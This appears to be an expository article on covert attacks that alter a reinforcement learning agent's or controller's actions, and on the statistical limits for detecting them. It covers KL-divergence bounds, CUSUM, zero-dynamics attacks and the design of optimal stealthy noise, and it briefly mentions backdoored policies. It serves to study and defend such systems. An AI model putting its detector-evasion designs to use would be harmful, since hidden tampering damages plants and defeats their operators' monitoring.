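# Attacks that alter a reinforcement learning agent's actions, and how well statistics can detect them

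## How an action can be altered and what a statistical test can reveal

A controller is a program or device that steers a system. It reads the system's state, chooses an action, and sends the action to an actuator, such as a valve, motor or power switch, which carries it out. The system responds, and the cycle repeats. Engineers design some controllers from a known model of the system. Others use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers usually call these controllers agents.

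The control channel is the path from the controller's decision to its effect on the system, including the actuator. An attacker who takes over part of this path can replace the intended action, which the controller chose, with a different executed action. For example, a cooling system might receive "half power" when the controller sent "full power". If the controller has no sensor on the channel, it cannot observe the replacement directly. However, the system responds to the executed action, and over many steps its responses may differ statistically from those the intended actions would have produced. Research on these attacks examines how much harm an attacker can do before this difference becomes detectable.

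### The loop as a Markov decision process

Much of the theory describes the loop as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when the system is in state s and receives action a, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the controller chooses action a in state s. Some researchers evaluate a policy by its average reward per step over a long run. Others use a discounted sum, which multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

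An invented example shows what a swapped action does to this model. A controller can switch a pump on or off. With the pump on, the water in a tank rises during the next minute with probability 0.9; with the pump off, other inflow makes it rise with probability 0.3. An attacker now turns one in ten "on" commands into "off". After an intended "on", the water rises with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. In general, if the attacker executes action ā with probability φ(ā | s, a) when the controller intends a, the controller faces the altered transition probabilities

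P^φ(s′ | s, a) = Σ φ(ā | s, a) P(s′ | s, ā), summed over all ā.

To the controller, the attack looks like a change in how the system responds to its commands. A statistical test has to detect the difference between 0.9 and 0.84.

An attack on actions alone requires neither false observations nor a bad policy. In an attack on observations, the attacker falsifies what the controller reads, and the controller chooses a poor action that the system executes unchanged. Tampering with rewards or training data happens earlier, while the agent is learning, and leaves it with a bad policy. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a backdoor attack in which the adversary supplies the policy. That policy performs well enough in the original MDP to pass testing, then misbehaves once a trigger slightly perturbs the system's dynamics.

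### What the attacker knows and what the controller sees

Results in this field are hard to compare without knowing what information each side has. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, assume the attacker can read the state and knows the controller's reward function. In their white-box case, the attacker also knows the transition probabilities and the policy. In their black-box case, it knows neither and must learn an attack by reinforcement learning. Santi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs*, place the attacker in the actuator or on the line leading to it, and assume it fully knows the policy, the dynamics and the current state.

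*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) studies linear systems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise. It assumes that the attacker knows the system's equations, the noise statistics and every intended action. The attacker may also see the states or delayed measurements, but never the noise itself. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) covers attackers that follow a deterministic plan and attackers that adapt to partial observations of the system.

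These assumptions are generous to the attacker. If a theorem caps the damage that a fully informed attacker can do, the cap also holds for an intruder who knows less. But a simulation in which a fully informed attacker succeeds doesn't show whether a real intruder could gather the same information.

The attacker may also control the sensors. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker who eavesdrops until it has a model of the system, then takes over the controls and sends the agent false states generated from that model. The agent's test then runs on data produced by the attacker. In the other settings just described, the attacker cannot alter the sensor readings.

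Russo and Proutiere assume the case most favourable to the controller, in which it sees the true states and remembers its own intended actions. It can therefore check whether the system responded to each command as it should. The reward doesn't help with this check, because the controller computes it from the state and the intended action rather than the executed one. Russo and Proutiere contrast this with earlier work in which the reward depends on the altered action, and they note that their method extends to rewards that the system supplies.

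In the model of Santi and colleagues, the controller tests only the sequence of states and does not learn its average reward until the end. The controller in Bai and colleagues' model has less direct information. It receives noisy measurements, and a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating a hidden state) uses them to predict the next measurement. The innovation is the difference between the actual measurement and the prediction. In normal operation, the innovations in this model are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and an attack can show up as a departure from that pattern.

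### Two hypotheses and two errors

A detector uses the controller's record to choose between two hypotheses: the system is running normally, or it is under attack. A false alarm occurs when the detector reports an attack during normal operation, and a missed detection occurs when it reports normal operation during an attack. Judging a detector requires the probabilities of both errors, because a detector that always raises the alarm never misses an attack but gives a false alarm with probability 1.

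A detector that ignores the data and raises the alarm at random with probability q has false-alarm probability q and missed-detection probability 1 − q, which sum to 1. A detector does better than chance only if this sum is below 1. Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy when no detector can bring the sum below 1.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the detector that misses the fewest attacks for a given limit on false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) state the lemma for a single observation in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. The detector computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the observation under attack divided by its density in normal operation, and raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a threshold. The lemma also applies to long records, because one can treat a whole record as a single observation.

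The readings in a control loop depend on one another, and this complicates the ratio only slightly. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, write the log-likelihood ratio of a dependent sequence as a sum with one term per step, in which each term conditions on everything observed so far. In an MDP with a known policy the terms become simpler still. The policy chooses the intended action in the same way with or without an attack, so its probability cancels, and Russo and Proutiere are left with

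ln [ P^φ(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s, a) ].

In the tank, an intended "on" contributes ln(0.84/0.90) = −0.07 if the water then rises, which is weak evidence for normal operation. If the water does not rise, it contributes ln(0.16/0.10) = +0.47. Intended "off" commands contribute nothing because the attacker does not alter them.

How small can the two errors be together? Let A be the set of records on which the detector raises the alarm, P₀ the distribution of records in normal operation and P₁ their distribution under attack. The false-alarm probability is P₀(A) and the missed-detection probability is 1 − P₁(A). Their sum is

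1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

The sum is smallest when the bracket is largest, which happens when A contains exactly the records that are more probable under attack. The bracket then equals the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. So the smallest sum of the two errors that any detector can achieve is 1 minus the total variation distance.

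This sum gives false alarms and missed detections equal weight, but an operator may weight them differently. Someone who tests every minute and expects an attack once in ten years will want far fewer false alarms than the detector that minimises the sum produces, and will accept more missed detections in exchange.

### KL divergence and its two directions

Total variation distance answers the question exactly for a record of fixed length, but it does not add up over time. It can never exceed 1, and computing it for a long dependent record is often hard. Most of the theory therefore works with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two densities f₁ and f₀ it is

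D(f₁ ‖ f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) ln [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx,

the average log-likelihood ratio when the data come from f₁. It is zero only when the distributions coincide, and for independent readings the total is the sum over readings. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Santi and colleagues use base 2, so their figures are in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The divergence D depends on the order of the two distributions. For the tank after an intended "on", D(attack ‖ normal) is 0.0172 nats and D(normal ‖ attack) is 0.0151. Both values matter because, as Xie and colleagues explain, the log-likelihood ratio rises by an average of D(attack ‖ normal) per reading during an attack and falls by an average of D(normal ‖ attack) per reading in normal operation.

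In the tank example, the controller gets more evidence of the attack if its test includes its own commands. Suppose the controller tosses a fair coin each minute to choose between "on" and "off". If it tests the water level together with its commands, it gets half of 0.0172, or 0.0086, nats of evidence per minute. If it tests the water level alone, it compares a rise probability of 0.57 with the normal 0.60 and gets only 0.0019 nats per minute, less than a quarter as much.

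The Chernoff-Stein lemma relates KL divergence to how fast the best detector can reduce one error probability as the number of readings n grows, while keeping the other below a fixed level.

- With false alarms held fixed, the probability of a missed detection shrinks roughly like exp(−n · D(normal ‖ attack)). Santi and colleagues prove this version for Markov chains.
- With missed detections held fixed, the probability of a false alarm shrinks roughly like exp(−n · D(attack ‖ normal)). Bai and colleagues build their definition of stealth on this version.

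The divergence takes its arguments in this order because a missed detection occurs when an attack produces a record typical of normal operation. Along such a record, the logarithm of P₀/P₁ grows by about D(normal ‖ attack) per step. After n steps, the probability of such records under attack is about exp(−n · D(normal ‖ attack)) times their probability under normal operation. The same argument with the two hypotheses exchanged gives the rate for false alarms.

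The two rates can differ greatly. For example, an attack might look exactly like normal operation except that one step in a hundred sends the system into a state that normal operation never reaches. D(attack ‖ normal) is then infinite, which is correct because a detector that raises an alarm only when that state occurs never gives a false alarm, and its chance of missing the attack still falls to any level the operator chooses if the record is long enough. D(normal ‖ attack) is only about 0.01 nats, which is also correct because an attack lasting n steps never reaches that state with probability 0.99ⁿ. Reporting only one of the two KL divergences could therefore make the attack look either obvious or nearly undetectable.

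The definition of "stealthy" also varies between papers, which use ε for different quantities. Bai and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps missed detections at or below a fixed level can make false alarms decay at an exponential rate greater than ε. Russo and Proutiere bound the information rate, the long-run value of D(attack ‖ normal) per step. These two definitions are closely related and use the same order of KL. Santi and colleagues call an attack ε-covert if the smallest sum of the two errors equals 1 − ε. Their ε is therefore a total variation distance over the whole record and can never exceed 1, whereas ε in the first two papers measures evidence per step.

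### A reading that shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation

Suppose that a reading follows the Gaussian distribution N(0, 1) in normal operation, with mean 0 and variance 1, and N(0.2, 1) under attack. One can think of it as an innovation scaled to unit variance, which an altered action has pushed slightly off centre. Successive readings are independent. The log-likelihood ratio of one reading x is

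ℓ(x) = 0.2x − 0.02.

The log-likelihood ratio of a single reading averages +0.02 under attack and −0.02 in normal operation. The KL divergence is therefore 0.02 nats per step, and it is the same in either order because the variances are equal. The ratio's standard deviation is 0.2, ten times the size of its average, so one reading provides almost no evidence, and a test must combine many readings to average out the noise.

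The best test on n readings uses only their mean, which follows N(0, 1/n) or N(0.2, 1/n). A threshold of 0.1, halfway between 0 and 0.2, minimizes the sum of the two error probabilities. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 2Φ(0.1√n) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

| Readings | Total KL divergence (nats) | Total variation distance | Smallest sum of the two errors |
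|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

After 100 readings, the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed attack still sum to at least 32%. With the halfway threshold, each is about 16%. An operator who sets the false-alarm probability at 5% misses the attack 36% of the time. An attack that stops after 100 steps therefore has a fair chance of going unnoticed, while one that runs for 1,000 steps has almost none.

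The example also shows a limitation of the Chernoff-Stein lemma, which gives a long-run rate rather than the error probability for a particular record. Using exp(−n · 0.02) as the probability of a missed detection gives 14% after 100 readings, but the true figure is 36% with false alarms held at 5%. After 1,000 readings, the formula gives 2 in a billion, while the true figure is about 1.4 in a million. The exponent is correct in the limit, but the formula overstates the detector's performance at lengths that matter in practice. Performance is worse still if the detector has to reduce both errors together, because with the threshold halfway, each error decays at a rate of only 0.005 per step, a quarter of the KL divergence.

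### When the attack can begin at any time

The detector so far has used a fixed number of readings, but while a controller is running, it can instead decide after each reading whether to stop. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test does this with two thresholds on the accumulated log-likelihood ratio. It declares an attack at the upper threshold, declares normal operation at the lower one, and takes another reading in between. If the readings are independent, no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer readings on average, whether or not there is an attack. Tartakovsky and colleagues describe how Tze Leung Lai extended this result to dependent data in 1981. The extension holds in the limit as the permitted error probabilities go to zero, provided that the average log-likelihood ratio converges fast enough. In the Gaussian example, a fixed-length test needs 271 readings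 to bring both error probabilities down to 5%, while the sequential test needs a little over 130 on average, by Wald's approximation.

Wald's test still assumes that the attack is either present from the first reading or absent altogether, whereas a real attacker chooses when to start. If the detector added up log-likelihood ratios from the day the system started, 1,000 steps without an attack in the Gaussian example would bring the sum to about −20, and an attack would then need roughly another 1,000 steps to bring it back to zero.

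The CUSUM procedure (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced, removes this problem by never letting the sum go below zero:

W₀ = 0, and Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)).

The test raises the alarm when Wₙ reaches a threshold b. In normal operation the terms are negative on average, so W keeps falling back to zero. Once an attack starts, they are positive on average, so W climbs. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that the same rule follows from maximum likelihood, because at each step W is the log-likelihood ratio for the attack starting time that best fits the data so far.

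If the procedure runs long enough, it will give a false alarm even if nobody attacks. The natural measure of false alarms is therefore the mean time until one occurs, or its reciprocal, the false-alarm rate. The corresponding measure during an attack is the detection delay. Page arrived at his rule by intuition. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Gary Lorden later proved it asymptotically optimal and George Moustakides proved it exactly optimal. Optimal here means that, for a given false-alarm rate, the rule minimizes the average delay in the worst case over all starting times and all earlier data. The proofs require independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. The shortest delay any detector can achieve depends on D(attack ‖ normal).

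Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a shift half the size of the one above, from N(0, 1) to N(0.1, 1) at step 500. With a threshold of b = 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 readings. With b = 1 it would have detected the shift sooner, but it had already given a false alarm at step 112. Veeravalli and Banerjee tested the same shift with Albert Shiryaev's procedure, which assigns a prior probability to each possible starting time, and detection took about 500 readings. Each delay comes from one simulated run with its own threshold, so the difference is weak evidence about which method is better, but it suggests that delays can vary widely when the shift is small.

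CUSUM and the Neyman-Pearson test both need the distribution of the data under attack, which the controller does not know. The controller can instead use the attack distribution that best fits the data so far, which gives the generalised likelihood ratio test that Russo and Proutiere run alongside CUSUM. This test generally detects attacks more slowly or raises more false alarms than one that knows the attack distribution, so limits derived for a detector that knows the attack describe the controller's best case. An agent that learned its policy without building a model of the system also lacks the distribution of the data without an attack. Rani and Franceschetti have such an agent check incoming data against its learned estimates of future reward, so errors in those estimates limit which attacks it can detect.

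## Linear systems: the proven limit on hidden damage

Without noise, a linear system that starts in a known state responds to each sequence of actions in exactly one way. The controller then needs no statistics, because it can compute what its commands should have produced and raise an alarm at any mismatch. But the controller often doesn't know the full starting state, and its sensors may not cover every part of the system. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) shows which attacks can exploit these gaps.

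Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system's equations and its full state at all times. The controller knows the equations and sees the measurements. An attack is undetectable if the same measurements could have come from an unattacked system that started in some other state. Because the system is linear, subtracting the unattacked run from the attacked one gives a motion of the system, driven by the attack alone, that leaves every measurement at zero. Control theorists call such motions zero dynamics. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attack is undetectable if and only if it excites only zero dynamics.

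### A hidden state that grows

An invented system has two state variables, p and q, and one sensor, which reads p. The attacker adds a(k) to the intended action at step k:

p(k+1) = 0.5 p(k) + q(k) + a(k)

q(k+1) = 0.5 q(k) − 0.7 a(k)

Without an attack, both variables shrink towards zero. To hold p at zero, the attacker has to cancel the influence of q by choosing a(k) = −q(k). Putting this into the second equation gives q(k+1) = 1.2 q(k), so q grows by 20% per step while the sensor reads zero.

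The factor 1.2 is an invariant zero of the system, a growth factor at which the state and the input can move together without affecting the measurements. If the coefficient −0.7 were 0.2 instead, the factor would be 0.3, and the hidden motion would die out. A second sensor on q would rule out the attack.

If q starts at exactly zero, the attacker has to give it a small push, which shows up in the sensor reading p. Suppose the attacker adds −0.01 × 1.2ᵏ at step k while the controller's command stays constant. The reading moves by at most 0.01 and returns to zero, but after 50 steps q is off by 91. If the sensor has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the entire record contains less than 0.0002 nats of evidence, however long it runs. No detector could bring the sum of its false-alarm and missed-detection probabilities below 0.99. But the attacker's signal grows by 20% per step, so in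 practice the actuator's physical limits would eventually stop the attack.

Pasqualetti and colleagues show that the controller can't expose such an attack by injecting a secret test signal. In a linear system, the response to the test signal adds to the response to the attack, so the signal can't reveal an attack that leaves no trace without it. For the same reason, an attack that is undetectable in the noiseless system stays undetectable when noise is added. Noise can also hide attacks that would otherwise be detectable, because the attacker can use signals that resemble the noise. In one of their examples, an undetectable attack destabilises a model power network with three generators.

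The standard version of the attack needs an exact model of the system, as *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) points out. In *Stealthy Adversaries Against Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Park, Lee and colleagues constructed a robust attack that needs only an approximate model of a system with unstable zeros. The effect of such attacks on the output is negligible but not zero. The 2025 paper surveys defences, including one that checks the measurements backward in time against adaptive thresholds and others that stabilise the zero dynamics to reduce the attack's effects.

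### The Kalman filter set-up

Bai and colleagues assume that the system has no invariant zeros, so the attacker can hide only in the noise. Their system is

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + wₖ

yₖ = C xₖ + vₖ

where x is the state, u the intended action, y the measurement, and w and v are independent Gaussian noises. The controller's Kalman filter keeps an estimate x̂ of the state and updates it by

x̂ₖ₊₁ = A x̂ₖ + B uₖ + K zₖ, with zₖ = yₖ − C x̂ₖ.

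Here z is the innovation, whose covariance in normal operation is Σ_z, and K is a fixed matrix that sets how strongly the filter corrects itself. The attacker executes ũ instead of u, but the filter still uses u, so its predictions get worse. The controller may compute its commands by any rule.

Bai and colleagues measure harm by how much worse the predictions get. For a system with one output, they take the mean squared error of the predicted output, average it over a long run, and divide it by the normal variance of the innovation. An added error of 0.2 means the attack has raised the mean squared prediction error by a fifth of that variance. For a system with several outputs, the matrix Σ_z replaces the single variance.

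Their definition of ε-stealthy limits how fast false alarms can decay, and their first theorem relates this limit to the information rate of the measurements. If an attack is ε-stealthy, its information rate is at most ε. The converse holds if the measurements are ergodic, meaning that averages over one long record converge to their expected values.

One can compute the rate from the innovations, because the filter converts measurements into innovations without losing information. This is much easier, since innovations are independent of one another without an attack. Bai and colleagues show that an attack can become detectable by changing the distribution of individual innovations or by making successive innovations depend on one another, and their formula for the rate has one term for each effect.

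### Deriving the bound

Take one output first. Let m be the average squared innovation under attack, divided by its normal value. For a given m, the attacker leaves the least evidence if the innovations are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. Any dependence between them would add evidence, and of all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian is the closest in KL divergence to the normal one. The information rate is then ½(m − 1 − ln m), so every ε-stealthy attack must satisfy

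½(m − 1 − ln m) ≤ ε.

The left side increases with m once m is above 1. The largest value that m can take is therefore the number d, at least 1, that solves

d = 2ε + 1 + ln d.

The innovation is the prediction error plus the sensor noise. The attack doesn't change the sensor noise, so any increase in the squared innovation comes from the prediction error, which can therefore rise by at most d − 1.

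With N_y outputs, the attacker does best by spreading the evidence equally over them, because each further unit of evidence on the same output allows less additional error. The bound becomes

added error ≤ N_y (d − 1), where d = 2(ε/N_y) + 1 + ln d.

For one output, it gives these values:

| Information rate ε (nats per step) | d | Largest added error, d − 1 | Approximation 2√ε |
|---|---|---|---|
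| 0.001 | 1.065 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 3.51 | 2.00 |

The square root appears because ½(m − 1 − ln m) is close to (m − 1)²/4 when m is near 1. It favours the attacker, who can make the attack a hundred times less informative by giving up only about nine-tenths of the damage. For large ε, the bound instead grows in proportion to ε, by about 2 for each additional nat.

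If an attack exceeds the bound, the best possible test detects it at a rate above ε, but the test the operator has installed may not.

### The attack that reaches the bound

To reach the bound, the attacker has to make the innovations look like normal ones with a larger variance. This requires control over how the disturbance shows up in the outputs, which the attacker has if the system is right-invertible. Roughly, a system is right-invertible if, for any sequence of outputs, some sequence of actions produces it. Such a system needs at least as many inputs as outputs.

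The attacker first draws independent Gaussian noise ζ with covariance (d − 1)Σ_z. It then passes ζ through the right inverse of the filter's error dynamics (the system with A − KC in place of A) to compute the disturbance φ that will add this noise to the innovations, and executes ũₖ = uₖ + φₖ. Each innovation is the sum of the attack-free innovation and an independent draw of ζ, so its covariance is dΣ_z. The innovations remain Gaussian and independent, so every inequality in the derivation becomes an equality.

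A system with one state shows what the right inverse does. Let xₖ₊₁ = 0.8xₖ + uₖ + wₖ and yₖ = xₖ + vₖ, with both noises of variance 1. The filter's gain K comes out at 0.46, and the attacker's disturbance is

φₖ = ζₖ₊₁ − 0.34 ζₖ.

The attacker generates ζ itself, so it can draw each value one step ahead. The first term introduces fresh noise, and the second cancels what the filter's error would otherwise carry over from the previous step. At ε = 0.01, the variance of the prediction error rises 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88. Without the second term, the noise would be unshaped and successive innovations would be correlated, but in this example the attacker would still add only about a tenth less error than the optimal attacker at the same information rate.

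Whether the attack is random matters more. A deterministic attack, which follows a plan fixed in advance, shifts the means of the innovations and leaves their covariance unchanged. If it shifts an innovation by μ standard deviations, it adds μ² to the squared error and reveals ε = μ²/2 nats of information, so the added error is exactly 2ε. For the shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, ε is 0.02 and the added error is 0.04. Random noise with the same information rate adds 0.31, nearly eight times as much. Russo and Proutiere likewise find that random attacks are generally better than deterministic ones in a linear system whose controller reads the state directly. Deterministic attacks are easier to design, however. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* reduces finding the best one to a standard control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs,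 and solves it explicitly.

Bai and colleagues' results show that, in right-invertible systems, an attacker who sees the state can do no more damage than one who doesn't. Their upper bound holds for attackers who see the states or delayed measurements, and the attack that reaches it uses no live information except the intended action uₖ. The attacker needs uₖ because it replaces the whole command and must send uₖ + φₖ. An intruder who could add a disturbance downstream would not need uₖ, but would still need the system's matrices and noise covariances to design φ. The conclusion applies to attackers who want to make predictions worse. One who wants to steer the state to a particular dangerous value could well benefit from seeing it.

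If the system is not right-invertible, the upper bound still holds, but the attacker may be unable to reach it. For instance, when a system has more outputs than inputs, the attacker can't shape the noise in every output independently. Bai and colleagues offer a heuristic attack for such systems. It feeds back the filter's error to remove as much memory as possible from the innovations, chooses the noise so that their covariance is close to a multiple of Σ_z, and scales the result to the permitted ε. In their numerical example, the attack does somewhat less damage than the bound allows. In *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, Ye and Tang (2025) describe the reliance on right-invertibility as the main restriction of this work, since other systems have only suboptimal attacks and looser bounds.

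### Can an undetectable attack do damage?

Setting ε = 0 gives d = 1 and an added error of zero. Bai and colleagues state as a corollary that a strictly stealthy attacker cannot degrade performance at all. This result does not hold in general, because it depends on the system having no invariant zeros and on measuring harm by prediction error.

The system with the hidden variable q shows what happens when there is an invariant zero. The attack on it reveals less than 0.0002 nats in total, so its information rate is zero. The output's prediction error, the only harm Bai and colleagues count, also barely changes. The inequality therefore still holds, but it no longer measures the damage, because q never appears in the output. Assuming no invariant zeros excludes this case. Before relying on the corollary, an operator would have to check the actual plant for invariant zeros, especially ones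 that make hidden motions grow.

The measure can also miss harm in a system without invariant zeros. Suppose that two pumps fill the same tank, one cheap to run and one expensive, and that the controller measures only the water level. An attacker who turns the cheap pump down and the expensive one up by the same amount leaves the level unchanged. The distribution of the measurements and the prediction error stay the same, but the operator pays more. More generally, a worse prediction does harm by leading the controller to worse actions, and the amount of harm depends on a control objective that the theorem leaves out.

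The corollary also covers only attacks on actions. In *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (2020), the attacker intercepts the innovation on its way to a remote estimator and flips its sign. The flipped innovation has the same distribution as an unaltered one, but it makes the estimator adjust its estimate in the wrong direction. By the paper's formula, this would multiply the error variance of the one-state system above by about five.

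### Larger systems and other goals

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta first studied plants with one input and one output, in *Security in Stochastic Control Systems*. Kung, Dey and Shi (2017) later proved, in *The Performance and Limitations of ϵ-Stealthy Attacks on Higher Order Systems*, that the limits on ε-stealthy attacks for scalar systems do not always extend to systems with several states. In some cases, an ε-stealthy attack on these larger systems can do damage "of arbitrary magnitude".

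This is consistent with the bound of Bai and colleagues, which also covers systems with several states, because their bound is on the output error. In the system with p and q, the output error stays tiny while the state error grows without limit, so a bound on the output error doesn't limit the state error. A result for one state variable therefore doesn't carry over to a real plant, where the sensors may not measure some directions of motion.

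Russo and Proutiere reach a conclusion more favourable to the controller. In their linear model, an attack is not stealthy if the closed loop is unstable, because their controller observes the whole state, including any variable that grows. The attack on the power network is undetectable because that system's measurements cover only part of the state.

Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, measure harm in the state itself. The attacker wants to move the state of a stable one-state system by a mean squared distance of at least D from where it would have been. They compute the smallest information rate at which this is possible:

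ε = average over frequencies of ½[r − ln(1 + r)].

Here r is the power the attack adds to the output at a given frequency, divided by the output's normal power at that frequency. The expression in brackets is the one from the bound above with m = 1 + r, so the same trade-off applies separately at each frequency. The best attack is again Gaussian noise, but coloured, meaning its power varies with frequency. It adds relatively more power to the output at frequencies where the normal signal is already strong. The attacker needs only the system's input-output behaviour and the power spectrum of its output to design this noise.

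For small distortions, D is again proportional to √ε. It therefore goes to zero with ε, and the corollary still holds under this measure of harm, at least for a system with a single state that the sensor reads. But the detector in this model compares only the outputs, so normal variation in the intended actions counts as background and helps hide the attack. A controller that records its own commands could subtract their effect and would have a better chance of detecting the same disturbance. Fang and Zhu also assume that the attack signal is independent of the intended actions, which excludes controllers that respond to the disturbed output.

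In *Covertly Controlling a Linear System* (Amihood and Cohen, 2022), the intruder instead wants to take control of a system, either to stabilise it or to change how it behaves. The system is Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ, where Z is noise and U is the intruder's action, and an observer sees X without measurement noise. If the gain a makes the system unstable, the intruder cannot stabilise it covertly. Without intervention, X would grow without bound in magnitude, so the observer would notice that it stays within bounds.

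An intruder has more ways to attack undetected when the system is stable. Amihood and Cohen show that an intruder who sees the exact value of X can then covertly change the gain, or reset the system by replacing its state with a fresh draw from the normal long-run distribution. An intruder who learns only the sign of X, and uses it to keep the system bounded, cannot stay covert even if the system is stable. How much the intruder observes therefore affects whether it can hide, whereas seeing the state made no difference for the attacker of Bai and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the intruders have different goals and the sign-only result concerns one particular controller.

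These positive results have limits. In the journal version, Amihood and Cohen state that covert control of a stable system is possible under conditions on the parameters and the observation time. A calculation with Gaussian noise shows why both matter. Changing the gain from 0.50 to 0.52 gives the observer about 0.00027 nats of evidence per step. That adds up to 0.03 nats after 100 steps, which is almost nothing, but 2.7 nats after 10,000. A reset happens once, and it leaves about 0.005 nats of evidence when the gain a is 0.1 and 3.4 nats when a is 0.9. With the smaller gain, the effect of the current state fades almost at once even without a reset, so the reset that is easy to hide also changes the least.

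Observation time also matters for Bai and colleagues' bound, because it limits a long-run average, in which a short burst of damage can disappear. Bai and colleagues credit Zhang and Venkitasubramaniam (2016) with extending their original setup to a finite horizon and to systems with several states whose statistics may change over time.

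## Markov decision processes: the trade-off between harm and information rate

The limits for linear systems mostly concern how much an attack worsens the controller's predictions. An MDP has a reward, so one can measure harm directly as lost reward. Russo and Proutiere calculate how much reward an attacker can take away while giving the controller at most a chosen amount of evidence of the attack per step.

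A small invented example illustrates most of the theory. A machine is in either a good or a bad state and earns a reward of 1 for each step in the good state. Whatever the present state, the next state is good with probability 0.9 after the intended action and 0.5 after the attacker's only substitute action. The average reward per step is therefore 0.9 without an attack and 0.5 if the attacker replaces every action.

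### The attacker's own MDP

If the controller's policy π is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker sees the state s and the intended action a, so the pair (s, a) serves as the state of a new MDP, in which the attacker's action is the executed action ā. The next pair is (s′, a′) with probability

P(s′ | s, ā) π(a′ | s′).

The system responds to the executed action, and the controller then chooses its next intended action as usual. The attacker can set its own reward to anything. To do the most harm, it uses −r(s, a), the negative of the controller's reward.

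Standard results about MDPs then apply to the attacker. It needs no memory, because some optimal attack φ(ā | s, a) depends only on the current state and action. If it doesn't care about being detected, it doesn't need to randomize either. An attacker that knows the transition probabilities and the agent's policy can compute the best attack with the usual planning algorithms.

Because the controller computes its reward from the intended action, replacing that action does not reduce the reward at that step. The harm comes later, from the states the replacement leads to.

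### A bound on the lost reward

Russo and Proutiere bound the loss in discounted reward from any starting state. If no reward exceeds R in size, then

loss ≤ [2γR/(1 − γ)²] × largest total variation distance between P(· | s, a) and P(· | s, ā),

where the maximum runs over all states s and all pairs of actions a and ā.

The bound follows from a one-step argument. Replacing a with ā changes the distribution of the next state by at most this distance. The future discounted reward is at most R/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the replacement changes its expected value by at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the distance. Continuing the attack from the next state adds at most the full loss again. Both amounts arise one step later, so they are discounted by γ. Solving the resulting inequality for the loss gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

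The bound is very loose. In the machine example with γ = 0.95, the largest distance is 0.4 and the bound is 304. The machine's total discounted reward could not exceed 20 even if it stayed in the good state forever, and the worst attack causes a loss of 7.6. With this discount factor and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if no two actions differ by more than about 0.026 in total variation distance.

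Still, Russo and Proutiere's bound depends only on the MDP, while comparable bounds for attacks on observations depend on the controller's policy. They therefore suggest that the loss may depend mostly on the MDP, that a robust policy may not always exist, and that detecting attacks may be preferable.

The bound gives little support for this. An upper bound shows that no policy loses more than a certain amount, but some policies may lose far less. The bound doesn't depend on the policy only because the last step of the proof replaces an average over the controller's actions with the worst action. Keeping the average would give a tighter bound that depends on the policy.

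A better argument for this conclusion is that an attacker who can replace every action with any other can ignore the intended actions and run its own policy. If the reward depends only on the state, all of the controller's policies then earn the same under the worst attack.

This argument fails if the attacker can alter only some actions. If it can alter one action in ten, for example, a robot that keeps well away from a cliff will lose much less than one that takes the shortest path along the edge. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), whom Russo and Proutiere cite, looked for policies that withstand random perturbations of the action by treating the problem as a game between controller and adversary.

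Having to stay hidden also restricts the attacker, so detection can make robust policies more useful. A controller can combine detection with a robust policy. The construction in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses a likelihood-ratio statistic to test continuously whether the assumed transition probabilities still hold.

### Why a small change can be easy to detect

Earlier work often tried to keep attacks hidden by limiting the distance between the intended and the executed action. Russo and Proutiere show how to compute the most harmful attack under such a limit, but they argue that the limit doesn't make the attack stealthy. The controller never sees the executed action, so it can't measure this distance.

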